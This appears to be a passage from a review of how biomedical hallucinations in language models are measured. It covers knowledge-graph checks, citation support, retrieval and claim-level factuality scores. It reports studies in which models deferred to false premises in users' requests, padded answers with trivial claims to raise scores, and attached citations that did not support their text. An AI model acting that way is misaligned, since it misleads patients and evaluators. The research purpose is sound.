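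2. Choose the predicate. "Produces" becomes "found in taxon", which is slightly weaker because an organism can also contain a compound that it absorbed from elsewhere.
3. Search a knowledge graph. LOTUS, an open database of more than 750,000 pairs of compounds and organisms, contains this pair.
4. Search the literature under every name of the fungus and read the passages that mention both entities.
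5. Return a verdict, which is "supported", "contradicted" or "no evidence found".

Here both LOTUS and the literature contain the link, so the verdict is "supported", but this depends on the taxonomy. Many sources assign the strain drug companies use to another species, *Acremonium chrysogenum*, and a checker that followed those sources might find no link to *Sarocladium strictum*.

Checking a relation against a database alone often isn't enough. In a test on 12 organisms that experts had already linked to known antibiotics, the system in *Accelerating Antibiotic Discovery* could identify only five using links from the LOTUS database, but correctly flagged 11 using links that a model extracted from papers. PubMed is also incomplete. It indexes fewer than half of the references behind the LOTUS links.

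Some claims also need evidence from two papers. Reviewers had collected 27 pieces of evidence about these organisms, and only nine involved a single article that reported both isolating the compound and testing it against microbes. A checker that looks for one passage stating that a fungus makes an antibiotic would return "no evidence found" for many of the rest.

"Contradicted" is the hardest verdict to reach because databases rarely record that a link does not exist. BioGPT-Large's false claim that Streptomyces makes chloromonilicin would only get "no evidence found", since no entry records that it doesn't. To contradict a claim, a checker needs a paper with a negative result, a predicate that allows only one value (such as a molecular formula), or a formal rule that a reasoner can apply.

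Even recent models are unreliable at the grounding step when they work from memory. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), Born, Kambhatla and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 assign codes from SNOMED CT, a large clinical terminology, to terms in hospital discharge summaries. When the models worked without a look-up, 11% to 19% of the codes they produced did not exist.

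### Details that change the verdict

Two sentences can contain the same entities and deserve different verdicts, as these constructed examples show.

| Detail | Evidence supports | Evidence does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The body converts codeine into morphine. | The body converts morphine into codeine. |
| Negation | Children with chickenpox should not take aspirin. | Children with chickenpox should take aspirin. |
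| Dose | An overdose of paracetamol can cause liver failure. | A normal dose of paracetamol usually causes liver failure. |
| Species | Xylitol causes a dangerous fall in blood sugar in dogs. | Xylitol causes a dangerous fall in blood sugar in people. |
| Strength | Low HDL cholesterol is associated with heart disease. | Low HDL cholesterol causes heart disease. |

A plain triple can't record most of these details. Both sentences about paracetamol would become *paracetamol, causes, liver failure*, and a database containing this triple would support both. The checker therefore has to store the dose, the species and any negation alongside the triple, or compare the whole sentence with the evidence.

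Many systems use natural language inference (NLI) for that comparison. An NLI model takes a passage and a claim and classifies the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The model checks the claim only against that passage, so a false claim can be labelled as supported if the passage is bad. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) gives the example "aspirin is safe for children with viral infections". A poorly chosen passage could support this, although aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness, in such children. *MedRAGChecker* therefore also links the claim's entities to a knowledge graph, scores how plausible the relation is there, and combines that score with the NLI result.

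The verb determines how much evidence a claim needs. A survey can support "associated with", but "causes" usually requires experiments or other evidence that rules out a common cause. For HDL cholesterol, genetic studies and trials of drugs that raise it have generally not supported the causal claim. The antibiotic system similarly labels direct experimental evidence of activity as strong, and indirect or imprecise evidence as medium.

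### ChatGPT's disease associations

In *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification* (*iScience*), Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025) checked thousands of relations generated by ChatGPT. They asked it for pairs linking a disease to a drug, a symptom or a gene, with an ontology identifier for each entity. A program then looked up the names in four ontologies, including synonyms where available, and searched PubMed abstracts for the pairs.

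| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Drug, gene or symptom name found in ontology | Pair found in abstracts from 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and drug | 2,625 | 91% | 90% |
| Disease and gene | 5,008 | 80% | 89% |
| Disease and symptom | 5,466 | 61% | 62% |

The program found 98% of the disease names in the drug pairs and 99% in the symptom pairs. The 80% figure for gene names comes from the paper's detailed results, but its abstract gives 88% to 98% for genetic information. Hamed and colleagues also report that many of ChatGPT's identifiers were invalid or redundant, even when the names were right.

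ChatGPT often described symptoms in everyday or overly detailed phrases that the program couldn't match, such as "itchy blisters" where the ontology has "blister", so the 61% for symptoms doesn't mean that ChatGPT invented the other 39%.

The last column is the closest the study comes to measuring relation accuracy, but the test is much weaker. The program counted a pair as verified if both names appeared together in at least one abstract, whatever the abstract said about them. Hamed and colleagues state that they did not examine the meaning of the links, and they treat pairs the program didn't find as unverified rather than false.

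Checking that both names are real and appear together in an abstract can miss false relations. The study defines a disease–drug pair as a disease and a drug used to treat or manage it, but its sample of ChatGPT's output pairs breast cancer with carbamazepine, asthma with zidovudine and hypercholesterolemia with fluoxetine. These drugs treat epilepsy, HIV and depression respectively. All six names are real, so they should pass the ontology check. A single abstract about how carbamazepine interacts with a breast cancer drug would then be enough to verify the first pair.

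The prompt may have made the problem worse, because its example of a disease–symptom pair was "Epistaxis" and "Nosebleed", two names for the same thing.

### Why shared abstracts are weak evidence

Two common names will appear together by chance. If a collection has $N$ abstracts, of which $a$ mention the drug and $b$ mention the disease, and the two are unrelated, the expected number that mention both is

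$$\frac{ab}{N}.$$

Suppose a collection has 250,000 abstracts, roughly the size of the smallest one in the study, and 5,000 of them mention the disease and 50 mention the drug. We would expect one abstract to mention both by chance, and the probability of finding at least one is about 63%. If 500 abstracts mentioned the drug, we would expect ten to mention both, and we would be almost certain to find at least one.

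The result also depends on which abstracts are searched. Hamed and colleagues had ChatGPT link genes to biological processes as well. The program found 23% of these pairs in abstracts from 2009–2014 and 83% of the same pairs in abstracts from 2015–2019, so the increase is due to the abstracts rather than ChatGPT.

Even when two names appear together for a reason, the reason may not be the claimed relation. A drug and a disease may appear together because a trial found that the drug doesn't work against the disease, or because the drug causes the disease as a side effect.

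A useful control would be to pair each disease with a drug from another row of the list and repeat the search. If 70% of these shuffled pairs also appeared in the abstracts, 90% for the original pairs would be much less impressive. The checker would still have to read the passages to establish how the drug and disease are related.

Requiring many shared abstracts would reject true but rarely mentioned links. Hamed and colleagues found very little coverage of losartan together with hypertensive heart disease, although losartan is a standard drug for high blood pressure.

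### The missing-fact problem

When a checker finds no evidence for a relation, either the relation is false or the reference source is incomplete. Counting every missing relation as an error will therefore overstate the hallucination rate, but leaving missing relations out of the calculation will hide most of the invented ones.

In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (2025), Groza, Marcello and colleagues asked six models for the clinical features and causal genes of 10,892 diseases in Orphanet, a curated database of rare diseases. They then reviewed by hand 130 features that two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, had linked to genetic diseases but that Orphanet did not list.

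| Result of the review | Share of the 130 links |
|---|---|
| Published evidence, such as a case report | 42.3% |
| Already in OMIM, another curated database | 27.0% |
| Invalid | 30.7% |

Counting all 130 as hallucinations would have overstated the number of errors more than threefold, even though the researchers had picked features they expected to be more likely to be false. These features came from body systems that Orphanet didn't list for the disease at all.

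Still, "published evidence" is a weak standard. Features like failure to thrive and delayed growth occur in many genetic diseases, so a model can guess them, and there will probably be a published report of a patient with both the disease and the guessed feature. One such report doesn't prove that the disease causes the feature. The review may also have been too strict in places, since some features it marked "invalid" were real but secondary consequences of the disease.

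Some relations can't be checked against a database. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) examines triples from 20 model outputs about lung cancer. In about 61% of the triples that had to be excluded, at least one entity had no identifier, for example because it was a cell line or a newly named gene. Another 24% contained a phrase like "loss of ERK phosphorylation" instead of a single concept. If both entities had identifiers but the database lacked the relation, the triple counted as unsupported. The evaluation therefore ignored some facts missing from the database and counted others as errors.

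In a made-up example, a model states 1,000 relations, of which 800 are true and 200 are false, so its real error rate is 20%. A database contains 70% of the true relations and contradicts 40 of the false ones.

| Verdict | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 560 | 0 | 560 |
| Contradicted | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| No evidence found | 240 | 160 | 400 |

If we count relations without evidence as false, 440 of 1,000 are errors, or 44%. If we exclude them, 40 of 600 are errors, or 7%.

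Experts can correct the estimate without reading all 400 unresolved relations. Let $S$, $C$ and $U$ be the numbers of supported, contradicted and unresolved relations, and let $f$ be the share of false ones in a random sample of the unresolved. The estimated error rate is

$$\frac{C + fU}{S + C + U}.$$

If experts read 100 of the 400 and find 40 false, $f$ is 0.4 and the estimate is 20%, with a 95% range of about 17% to 23%. This assumes that the database has no errors and that the experts can settle every case.

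Publishing all three counts, instead of one error rate, lets readers see how much the result depends on the unresolved relations. Evaluators should also give the date of the database they used, as Groza and colleagues did with a December 2024 copy of Orphanet, because a newer edition can raise a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. Keeping the old copy lets them compare two models on the same facts, and rerunning the check on a newer copy shows which unresolved relations curators have since confirmed.

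### Why errors gather on rare entities

A model has few chances to learn a rare link and may then answer with a more familiar name, as with *Aspergillus*. In *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025) tested this on triples from SNOMED CT. They counted the PubMed documents that mention both entities in each triple, then turned the triples into questions such as what treats diabetes.

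Accuracy fell as the number of shared documents fell. BioMedLM, a model trained on PubMed, was 22.9% less accurate in relative terms on links with fewer than ten shared documents than on links with at least 1,000, and Meta's Llama 2 was 16.9% less accurate. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the size of the gap may not hold for newer models. The rare links matter because they make up 81% of the triples in the test set.

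Lack of exposure may not fully explain the lower accuracy on rare links. Yi and colleagues also used a technique called ROME to write the missing facts directly into BioMedLM. Accuracy improved greatly, but it remained 16.2% lower on rare links than on common ones. Many rare links have several correct answers, as when one disease has several associated conditions. If the scoring accepts only one answer, the other correct answers count as errors.

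According to *PhantomBench* (2026), models treat nonexistent concepts much like rare ones. Tests can therefore use invented names in place of rare concepts, which helps because rare facts are hard to verify in large numbers.

Born and colleagues found almost no relation between how common a clinical concept is and how often the models invented a code for it. The correlation was −0.039, which accounts for about 0.15% of the variation. This finding may not apply beyond identifiers, because a long number may be hard to memorise even for a common concept.

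Groza and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a disease's prevalence and how well the models described it, and they conclude that models don't merely mirror how often something appears on the web. But prevalence is a poor measure of how often a disease appears on the web. Researchers may write many papers about a disease that hardly anyone has, and every disease in Orphanet is rare. Yi and colleagues used a more direct test, the number of documents that mention both entities.

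### False relations in the question

A model can also state a false relation because the user's request assumes it. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When helpfulness backfires*, using drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. For example, a request might ask the model to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, although Tylenol is acetaminophen. The same group had found in an earlier study that the models could match these names almost perfectly.

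GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B did best but rejected only 21. The models are from 2023 and 2024, so these rates don't describe current chatbots.

The test distinguishes a lack of knowledge from deference to the user, which the test with invented details in patient cases couldn't do. The models had the relevant fact, so their answers must reflect a tendency to go along with the user. An evaluator who only asked whether acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug would have given them nearly perfect scores and missed this tendency.

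Changing the prompt helped. When Chen and colleagues told the models they could reject a request, GPT-4o rejected 31 of 50 and GPT-4 rejected 32. When the prompt also told them to recall the facts first, both rejected 47 and gave the correct reason. Llama 3 8B also rejected many more requests, but mostly without giving the correct reason. A user who believed the two drugs were different would be unlikely to add such instructions.

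The researchers then fine-tuned two of the models on 300 illogical requests. When tested on cancer drugs absent from the training data, GPT-4o mini rejected all 100 requests, up from 12 before fine-tuning, and gave the correct reason in 79. Llama 3 8B rejected 99, up from 30.

They conclude that this did not cause excessive rejection, but their results suggest it caused some. The fine-tuned GPT-4o mini complied with 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and Llama 3 8B with 12. Twenty requests are too few for a precise rate, but rejecting a quarter or more of reasonable requests would be a serious problem in practice.

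### Citations that don't support the sentence

The BioGen track of the Text Retrieval Conference tests whether the papers a system cites support its sentences. In 2025, systems answered 30 health questions that members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*). The systems searched PubMed and wrote answers of up to 250 words, with at most three citations per sentence.

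Experts compared each cited abstract with the sentence that cited it. The citation support rate is the share of citations that support their sentence, and citation coverage is the share of sentences with at least one supporting citation. The table shows four of the 17 systems whose output the experts assessed in full.

| System | Acceptable answers | Citation support rate | Citation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
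| UAmsterdam, Llama 8B | 100% | 92.4% | 73.8% |
| UAmsterdam, Llama 70B | 100% | 79.0% | 87.6% |
| HLTCOE, GPT-5 | 100% | 70.0% | 74.7% |
| Uniud run 3, Llama 3.1 8B | 93.3% | 22.6% | 30.8% |

The last system gave acceptable answers to almost every question, but most of its citations didn't support the text. The standard for acceptable answers was lenient, since an answer only had to address the question at least partially. The results still show that a model can write a reasonable answer from memory and attach papers that have little to do with it. A reader who saw real citations after a sentence would have no warning that they didn't support it.

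The two citation scores can also rank systems differently. UAmsterdam's smaller model had the highest support rate, but its larger model had supporting citations for more of its sentences. A system can raise its support rate by citing papers only where it has a very good match, so evaluators need both scores.

A cited paper can be relevant to a sentence without supporting it. Experts judged 94.8% of the documents cited by the GPT-5 system to be relevant, but only 70.0% to support the sentence. About a quarter of its citations were therefore relevant papers that didn't support the claim. An automatic evaluation put the same system's support rate at 94.5%, which suggests that it counted many papers as support when they were only relevant.

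Gupta and colleagues also set a task in which systems had to find papers that support or contradict a given sentence. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) describes this as a shift from testing whether a system can cite sources to testing whether it can also challenge an answer. A search that returns only supporting papers can make a disputed claim look settled.

The systems did badly at finding contradictions. In the expert evaluation, the organisers' baseline did best, with a precision of 8.33% and a recall of 10%. The scoring may be partly responsible, because it gives zero recall to any sentence that no paper contradicts. The sentences came from expert-curated answers, so there may have been few contradictions to find. Even so, a checker shouldn't treat a failed search for contrary evidence as proof that none exists.

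### What retrieval changes

Giving a model the relevant facts before it answers usually reduces errors. Joy and Su (2025), in *Federated Knowledge Retrieval Elevates Large Language Model Performance on Biomedical Benchmarks*, built a system that searches 61 biomedical data sources for relations involving the drug or disease in a question. The system turns these relations into sentences, such as "drug X inhibits gene Y", and adds them to the prompt. They tested two 2024 models on 798 questions about which gene matters most to how a drug treats a disease.

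| Model | Correct without retrieval | Correct with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 51.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 78.6% |

The smaller model, GPT-4o mini, gained much more, and with retrieval it did better than GPT-4o did without it. But retrieval also introduced errors. It corrected 245 of GPT-4o mini's wrong answers, yet the model's total of correct answers rose by only about 198, so about 47 correct answers must have become wrong. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 119 corrections and about 49 new errors. Extra facts can evidently lead a model away from an answer it would otherwise have got right.

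The test also made retrieval easier than in ordinary use, because the questions included identifiers for the drugs and diseases. Without them, a system would have to match the names to identifiers itself and would sometimes search for the wrong entity.

The benefit also depended on the type of relation. For questions about which drug treats a disease through a given biological process, overall accuracy stayed about the same. For questions about metabolites, the number of GPT-4o's answers that closely matched the reference rose from 30 to 53 out of 201.

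Another approach is to have the model write a database query instead of the answer. *Combining LLMs and Knowledge Graphs to Reduce Hallucinations in Biomedical Question Answering* (Pusch and Conrad, 2025) describes a system in which a program checks the query, corrects it where possible and runs it on a knowledge graph. The user can inspect the query and the result. GPT-4 Turbo wrote correct queries for 90% of 50 questions. A wrong query can still return real facts that answer a different question. The system also can't return facts missing from the graph.

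The most recent results show why evaluators shouldn't measure the effect of retrieval only by counting invented entities. Born and colleagues gave models five candidate SNOMED CT codes for each clinical term, chosen by how similar their names were to the term. The table compares this with having the models extract the terms and supply codes from memory.

| Model | Method | Codes that don't exist | Precision | Recall |
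|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | From memory | 13.6% | 72.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | With retrieval | 0% | 15.6% | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | From memory | 10.9% | 68.5% | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | With retrieval | 0.003% | 20.4% | 25.5% |

Retrieval almost eliminated nonexistent codes, but the models matched the reference annotations much less often. If the correct code isn't among the five candidates, a model can only choose a real but wrong code.

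However, retrieval raised Claude Opus 4.6's result on another score in the same study from 9.0% to 14.6%. This score measures how much of the correctly labelled text overlaps with the reference and gives each concept equal weight, so retrieval may have helped with rare concepts while hurting common ones. The researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing program, and they used that program to revise the reference annotations. They acknowledge that this favours their product in the accuracy comparison. The revision doesn't affect the count of nonexistent codes, which depends only on the official SNOMED CT release.

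## Scoring long answers claim by claim

A chatbot's answer to a medical question can run to several paragraphs and state dozens of relations, some true and some false. The all-or-nothing marks that Wysocka and colleagues used can't distinguish an answer with one wrong date from one that is wrong throughout. Evaluators can instead split each answer into claims, check them separately and report the answer's factual precision, which is the share of its claims that the reference source supports.

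### From an answer to a score

Most systems of this kind are based on a method that *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced for biographies. The current version has five steps.

1. Split the answer into claims that each contain one piece of information.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with the name of the drug.
3. Search the reference source for passages about the claim.
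4. Label the claim as supported or not supported.
5. Divide the number of supported claims by the total.

The definition of a single claim is partly a convention. The instructions in *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of models that explain hospital discharges to patients, include a sentence telling a patient to take 100 mg of metoprolol once a day for blood pressure and not to stop suddenly. The drug, dose, frequency and purpose together count as one claim, and the warning counts as another. Reassurance and small talk are not counted as claims.

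Suppose an answer contains $n$ claims, and let $s_i$ be 1 if the reference source supports claim $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The factual precision of the answer is

$$f = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{n}.$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f$ over the questions it answers, leaving out those it declines.

The formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. Medical questions often don't meet them, since guidelines from different countries can disagree.

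In the 2023 results, which cover models now long out of date, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Claims near the end of an answer were significantly less accurate than claims near the beginning, so a test that uses only short answers can underestimate how often a model is wrong in long ones.

Here is a made-up answer about methotrexate, already split into eight claims.

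| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Methotrexate treats rheumatoid arthritis. | Yes |
| Methotrexate blocks the enzyme dihydrofolate reductase. | Yes |
| Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a day. | No (once a week) |
| Methotrexate can damage the liver. | Yes |
| Methotrexate can harm a fetus. | Yes |
| Doctors often prescribe folic acid with methotrexate to reduce side effects. | Yes |
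| Methotrexate at higher doses treats some cancers. | Yes |
| US regulators approved methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis in 1978. | No (1988) |

The source supports six of the eight claims, so the factual precision is 6/8, or 0.75.

### Padding

Now suppose the model adds eight more claims: methotrexate is a drug, it is a chemical compound, some patients take it, doctors prescribe it, rheumatoid arthritis is a disease, the disease affects people, cancer is a disease, and the liver is an organ. All eight are true but useless to the reader. The score rises to 14/16, or 0.875, the same score the original answer would have received if the model had corrected the daily dose.

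Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, showed that a weak model can get a higher FActScore than a stronger one by making obvious statements. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and the much weaker GPT-2 to write biographies made of such statements. GPT-2's biographies scored 82.2%, compared with 54.0% for Mistral's ordinary ones.

Their remedy is to choose which claims to count before checking them. Core gives each claim $c$ a weight for how surprising it is,

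$$w(c) = \min_{h}\,\bigl(-\log p(c \mid h)\bigr),$$

where each $h$ is a statement that would be true of almost anything in the field, such as "X is a drug", and $p(c\mid h)$ is a model's estimate of how likely the claim is given that statement. With natural logarithms, a claim that is 99% likely gets a weight of 0.01 and a claim that is 5% likely gets 3.0. Core then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. "Methotrexate is a drug" would drop out because it says almost nothing, and a paraphrase of the liver warning would drop out because the warning already implies it.

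The table shows some of the results. For the medical questions, Jiang and colleagues checked claims by web search instead of against Wikipedia.

| Text | Score without Core | Score with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Biographies, Mistral, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Biographies, GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| Medical answers, Mistral, ordinary | 83.4% | 71.3% |
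| Medical answers, Mistral, obvious statements | 83.6% | 4.2% |
| Medical answers, Mistral, repetition | 87.3% | 1.8% |

Core clearly works against deliberate padding. It also lowered the scores of ordinary medical answers by 12 points, presumably because some of their true claims were easy, so scores with and without Core can't be compared. A surprising claim also isn't necessarily an important one. "Call an ambulance if you have crushing chest pain" is obvious, but it may be the most useful sentence in an answer.

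The splitter can also inflate the number of claims by accident. *MedRAGChecker* describes a small model that split one statement about how metformin works into two overlapping claims. The paper says such splits don't affect the scores of whole answers because both claims can be checked, but this seems too optimistic. If the splitter had counted one supported claim about methotrexate twice, the precision would have risen from 0.75 to 7/9, or 0.78.

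### Answers that say too little

Factual precision also favours short answers. A model that wrote only "Methotrexate treats rheumatoid arthritis" would score 1. In tests by Min and colleagues (2023), Alpaca and Vicuna models of the same size had almost the same precision, although Vicuna's biographies contained about three times as many claims. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of declined questions alongside precision.

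SAFE, a later checker that uses Google searches, combines precision with a recall term. Its score is called F1@K, where $K$ is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. If an answer has $S$ supported and $N$ unsupported claims,

$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K},$$

and the score is 0 if $S$ is 0. With $K$ set to 12, the methotrexate answers score as follows.

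| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1@12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One true claim | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| The original eight claims | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| The original plus eight trivial claims | 0.875 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The recall term in F1@K lowers the score of an answer that makes only one claim, but it also rewards padding more than precision alone does, because trivial claims raise both precision and recall. Evaluators who use F1@K therefore need to remove trivial and repeated claims before scoring.

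The result also depends heavily on $K$. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with $K$ at 64 and 66.4 with $K$ at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models compared, 92.8, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. *FactAlign* (2024) sets $K$ at 100. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, object that the choice of $K$ is subjective and report only precision. The prompt in SAFE's tests asks for as many details as possible, which suits an encyclopedia entry, but a patient asking whether to take tonight's tablet isn't better served by 64 facts than by five. The recall term also doesn't depend on which facts the answer contains, so an answer about methotrexate could reach $K$ without mentioning pregnancy.

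### DAHL

*DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) applies claim-by-claim scoring to biomedical questions. The researchers had GPT-4 write possible exam questions from 2,519 full-text papers in PubMed Central, then discarded those that made no sense without the paper. That left 8,573 questions in 29 categories, including anaesthesia and surgery. GPT-4o splits each answer into claims, and a smaller model with web search labels each claim true or false. The DAHL score is the share of claims labelled true in each answer, averaged across answers.

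| Model | DAHL score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.937 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 0.900 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 0.887 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.873 |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 0.761 |
| MPT 7B | 0.736 |

The models date from 2024 or earlier. Seo and colleagues conclude that size helps a great deal up to 7 or 8 billion parameters and much less after that. GPT-4o's lead is harder to interpret, because the team tested the open models in their raw pretrained form, whereas GPT-4o has had further training as an assistant. Its answers were also about twice as long as the others, at 2,321 characters on average. Every model supposedly had a limit of 256 tokens, which is usually little more than 1,000 characters of English.

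A score of 0.937 means that about one claim in 16 is wrong. If each answer had 20 claims and the errors were independent, about 27% of answers would contain no errors. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably higher, but answers with at least one error should still be much more common than "94% accurate" suggests.

Some exclusions may also raise the scores. An answer is excluded from the average if the checker labels any of its claims "unknown", which probably happens more with obscure topics. DAHL removes repeated sentences but doesn't prevent trivial ones from raising the score, which would matter if developers used the score to train models, as Seo and colleagues suggest.

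To compare the automatic scores with human judgement, two people split 99 answers into claims and checked them by hand. The correlation between the human and automatic scores was 0.55, so one set accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other. That may be enough to compare models over thousands of questions, but it is too weak a basis for deciding whether to trust a particular answer. Part of the disagreement came from claims that didn't make sense on their own. People used the surrounding text to work out what a pronoun referred to, whereas the automatic checker tended to label such claims false or unknown.

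### FActBench

In *FActBench*, Afzal, Vladika and Matthes (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o mini, two versions of Llama 3.1 and Mixtral, on four tasks: summarising biomedical articles, summarising them for lay readers, answering questions with expert-chosen passages, and answering the same questions without the passages. They checked each claim against the source document and, if that failed, against Wikipedia.

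A prompted language model and a natural language inference (NLI) model each checked the claims, and the claims that both accepted were also counted. Eight people with a medical background then estimated the factual correctness of 80 texts, 20 per task, on a scale from 1 to 100.

| Task | Prompted model | NLI model | Both agree | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 96.9 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
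| Lay summary | 97.6 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 88.7 |
| Answer with passages | 100.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
| Answer from memory | 88.2 | 31.6 | 31.3 | 62.7 |

Afzal and colleagues conclude that the joint vote agrees best with experts. Its score is very close to the experts' on summaries, but half theirs on answers from memory, and many people use chatbots for such answers. The original FActScore method comes closer on those answers, with 71.3. The NLI model probably rejects many true claims because the passages and Wikipedia don't mention them, which is the missing-fact problem. The comparison also uses averages over 20 texts, so it doesn't show whether the checkers and the experts agree on which texts are bad.

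The choice of checker therefore affects the main scores more than the choice of model. For GPT-4o mini's answers from memory, the prompted model accepted 95.8% of claims, the NLI model accepted 51.4%, and both accepted 50.3%. These figures include the Wikipedia check and are the better ones to cite. Without that check, the paper reports 44.5% and 50.4% for the two checkers and 47.5% for their joint vote. The last figure can't be a joint rate, because two checkers can't jointly accept more claims than the stricter one accepts alone, and it appears to be the average of the other two.

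### How splitting damages medical text

Splitting a sentence into claims can remove a condition that determines whether it is true. The advice "Patients should stop taking metformin if they develop severe kidney disease" is correct, but a splitter that extracts the smallest pieces of information might produce "Patients should stop taking metformin" and "Patients develop severe kidney disease". The first claim is false for most people who take the drug, and following it could harm them. Removing a condition can also make a false claim true. "Metformin is a suitable treatment for type 2 diabetes in people with severe kidney disease" is false, but it becomes true without "in people with severe kidney disease".

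In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) found such errors when they applied FActScore's splitting instructions to medical answers. One answer said that the doctors may recommend a specialist if certain tests are rare. The splitter produced the claim "The tests are rare", which the answer never stated. Other claims described the conversation instead of medicine ("I spoke to your doctor"), repeated each other or referred to an unnamed "they".

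Huang and colleagues wrote new instructions, with medical examples, that keep conditions attached to claims. They compared three ways of splitting answers into claims, using 300 answers that doctors had posted on Reddit and a model had rewritten in a chatbot's style. Two annotators judged the claims from only three of these answers.

| Splitter | Claims per answer | Valid claims in the sample | Precision, GPT-4o as checker | Precision, medical literature |
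|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 14 of 75 | 32.0% | 45.3% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 28 of 39 | 70.5% | 63.0% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 9 of 10 | 81.9% | 65.2% |

The answers are the same in every row, except those in which a splitter found no claims. With GPT-4o as the checker, their precision ranges from 32% to 82% depending on the splitter. With a medical model as the checker, the precision of MedScore's claims reaches 95%. VeriScore, which extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable, looks best partly because it extracts so few. It found no claims to check in 44 of the 300 answers.

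Core doesn't repair badly split claims. When Huang and colleagues applied it to MedScore's claims in the sample, the number of claims fell from 39 to 26, but the share that were valid barely changed, from 71.8% to 73.1%.

Splitting an answer into claims can drop a caveat even when the instructions are careful. A Yahoo! Answers reply to a question about fast weight loss mentioned starvation and laxatives, then advised against them. MedScore extracted a claim that laxatives are "mentioned as a method for weight loss", but none that the writer advised against using them.

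Splitting "A because B" into separate claims A and B can hide an error if both are plausible and only the link between them is wrong. Keeping related clauses together might avoid this. In *MedSNIP* (2026), Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues regrouped 5,755 claims from 276 medical answers into 2,524 "snippets", such as a laboratory value with its normal range or a diagnosis with the findings behind it.

Annotators labelled every snippet twice, once as a general statement and once for the patient in question. The labels differed for 124 snippets. Iqbal and colleagues report that 13.6% of snippets were false in general and 10.5% were false in context. These totals imply that roughly 100 snippets were false in general but right for the patient, and a checker without the patient's details would mark them as errors. Only about two dozen were right in general but wrong for the patient, although Iqbal and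 colleagues stress the danger of this kind of error.

The next table shows how well four models detected false statements, measured by F1.

| Checker | Single claims | Snippets grouped by people | Snippets grouped by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.321 | 0.431 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o | 0.344 | 0.401 | 0.301 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.235 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.238 | 0.278 | 0.201 |

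Snippets grouped by people helped all six checkers in the study. With automatic grouping, the practical option, only GPT-5.4 improved significantly, and four of the six did worse than with single claims. Among the statements that needed grouping, GPT-5.4 gained most on causal and conditional ones. To separate the effect of clearer wording from that of grouping, Iqbal and colleagues also rewrote the single claims without grouping them. This recovered about a quarter of the gain on grouped statements, so most of the gain came from the grouping itself.

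In larger units, a checker can miss a false part among several true ones. *CREDENCE* (2026) identifies this as the main way checkers fail on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and finds that splitting the units exposes the false part. It is therefore better to split a list of independent facts but keep a recommendation with its condition.

Liu and colleagues try to get both benefits by storing a claim as a triple with qualifiers. The metformin advice would become *patients, should stop taking, metformin* with the qualifier *condition: severe kidney disease*. The checker is given the whole statement but marks the triple and each qualifier separately, so a wrong qualifier loses only part of the credit. On 157 biographies, the method's scores agreed slightly better with human scores than VeriScore's did. Partial credit seems less suitable for medical advice. If a model wrote "mild" instead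 of "severe" kidney disease, half the claim would still count as supported, although the advice would take many patients off a drug they should be taking.

### Why a wrong dose counts the same as a wrong date

The methotrexate answer gives the wrong approval year (1978), which is harmless, and a daily schedule for a weekly dose, which can kill. Factual precision weights the two errors equally, so the answer would score 0.875 with either one alone.

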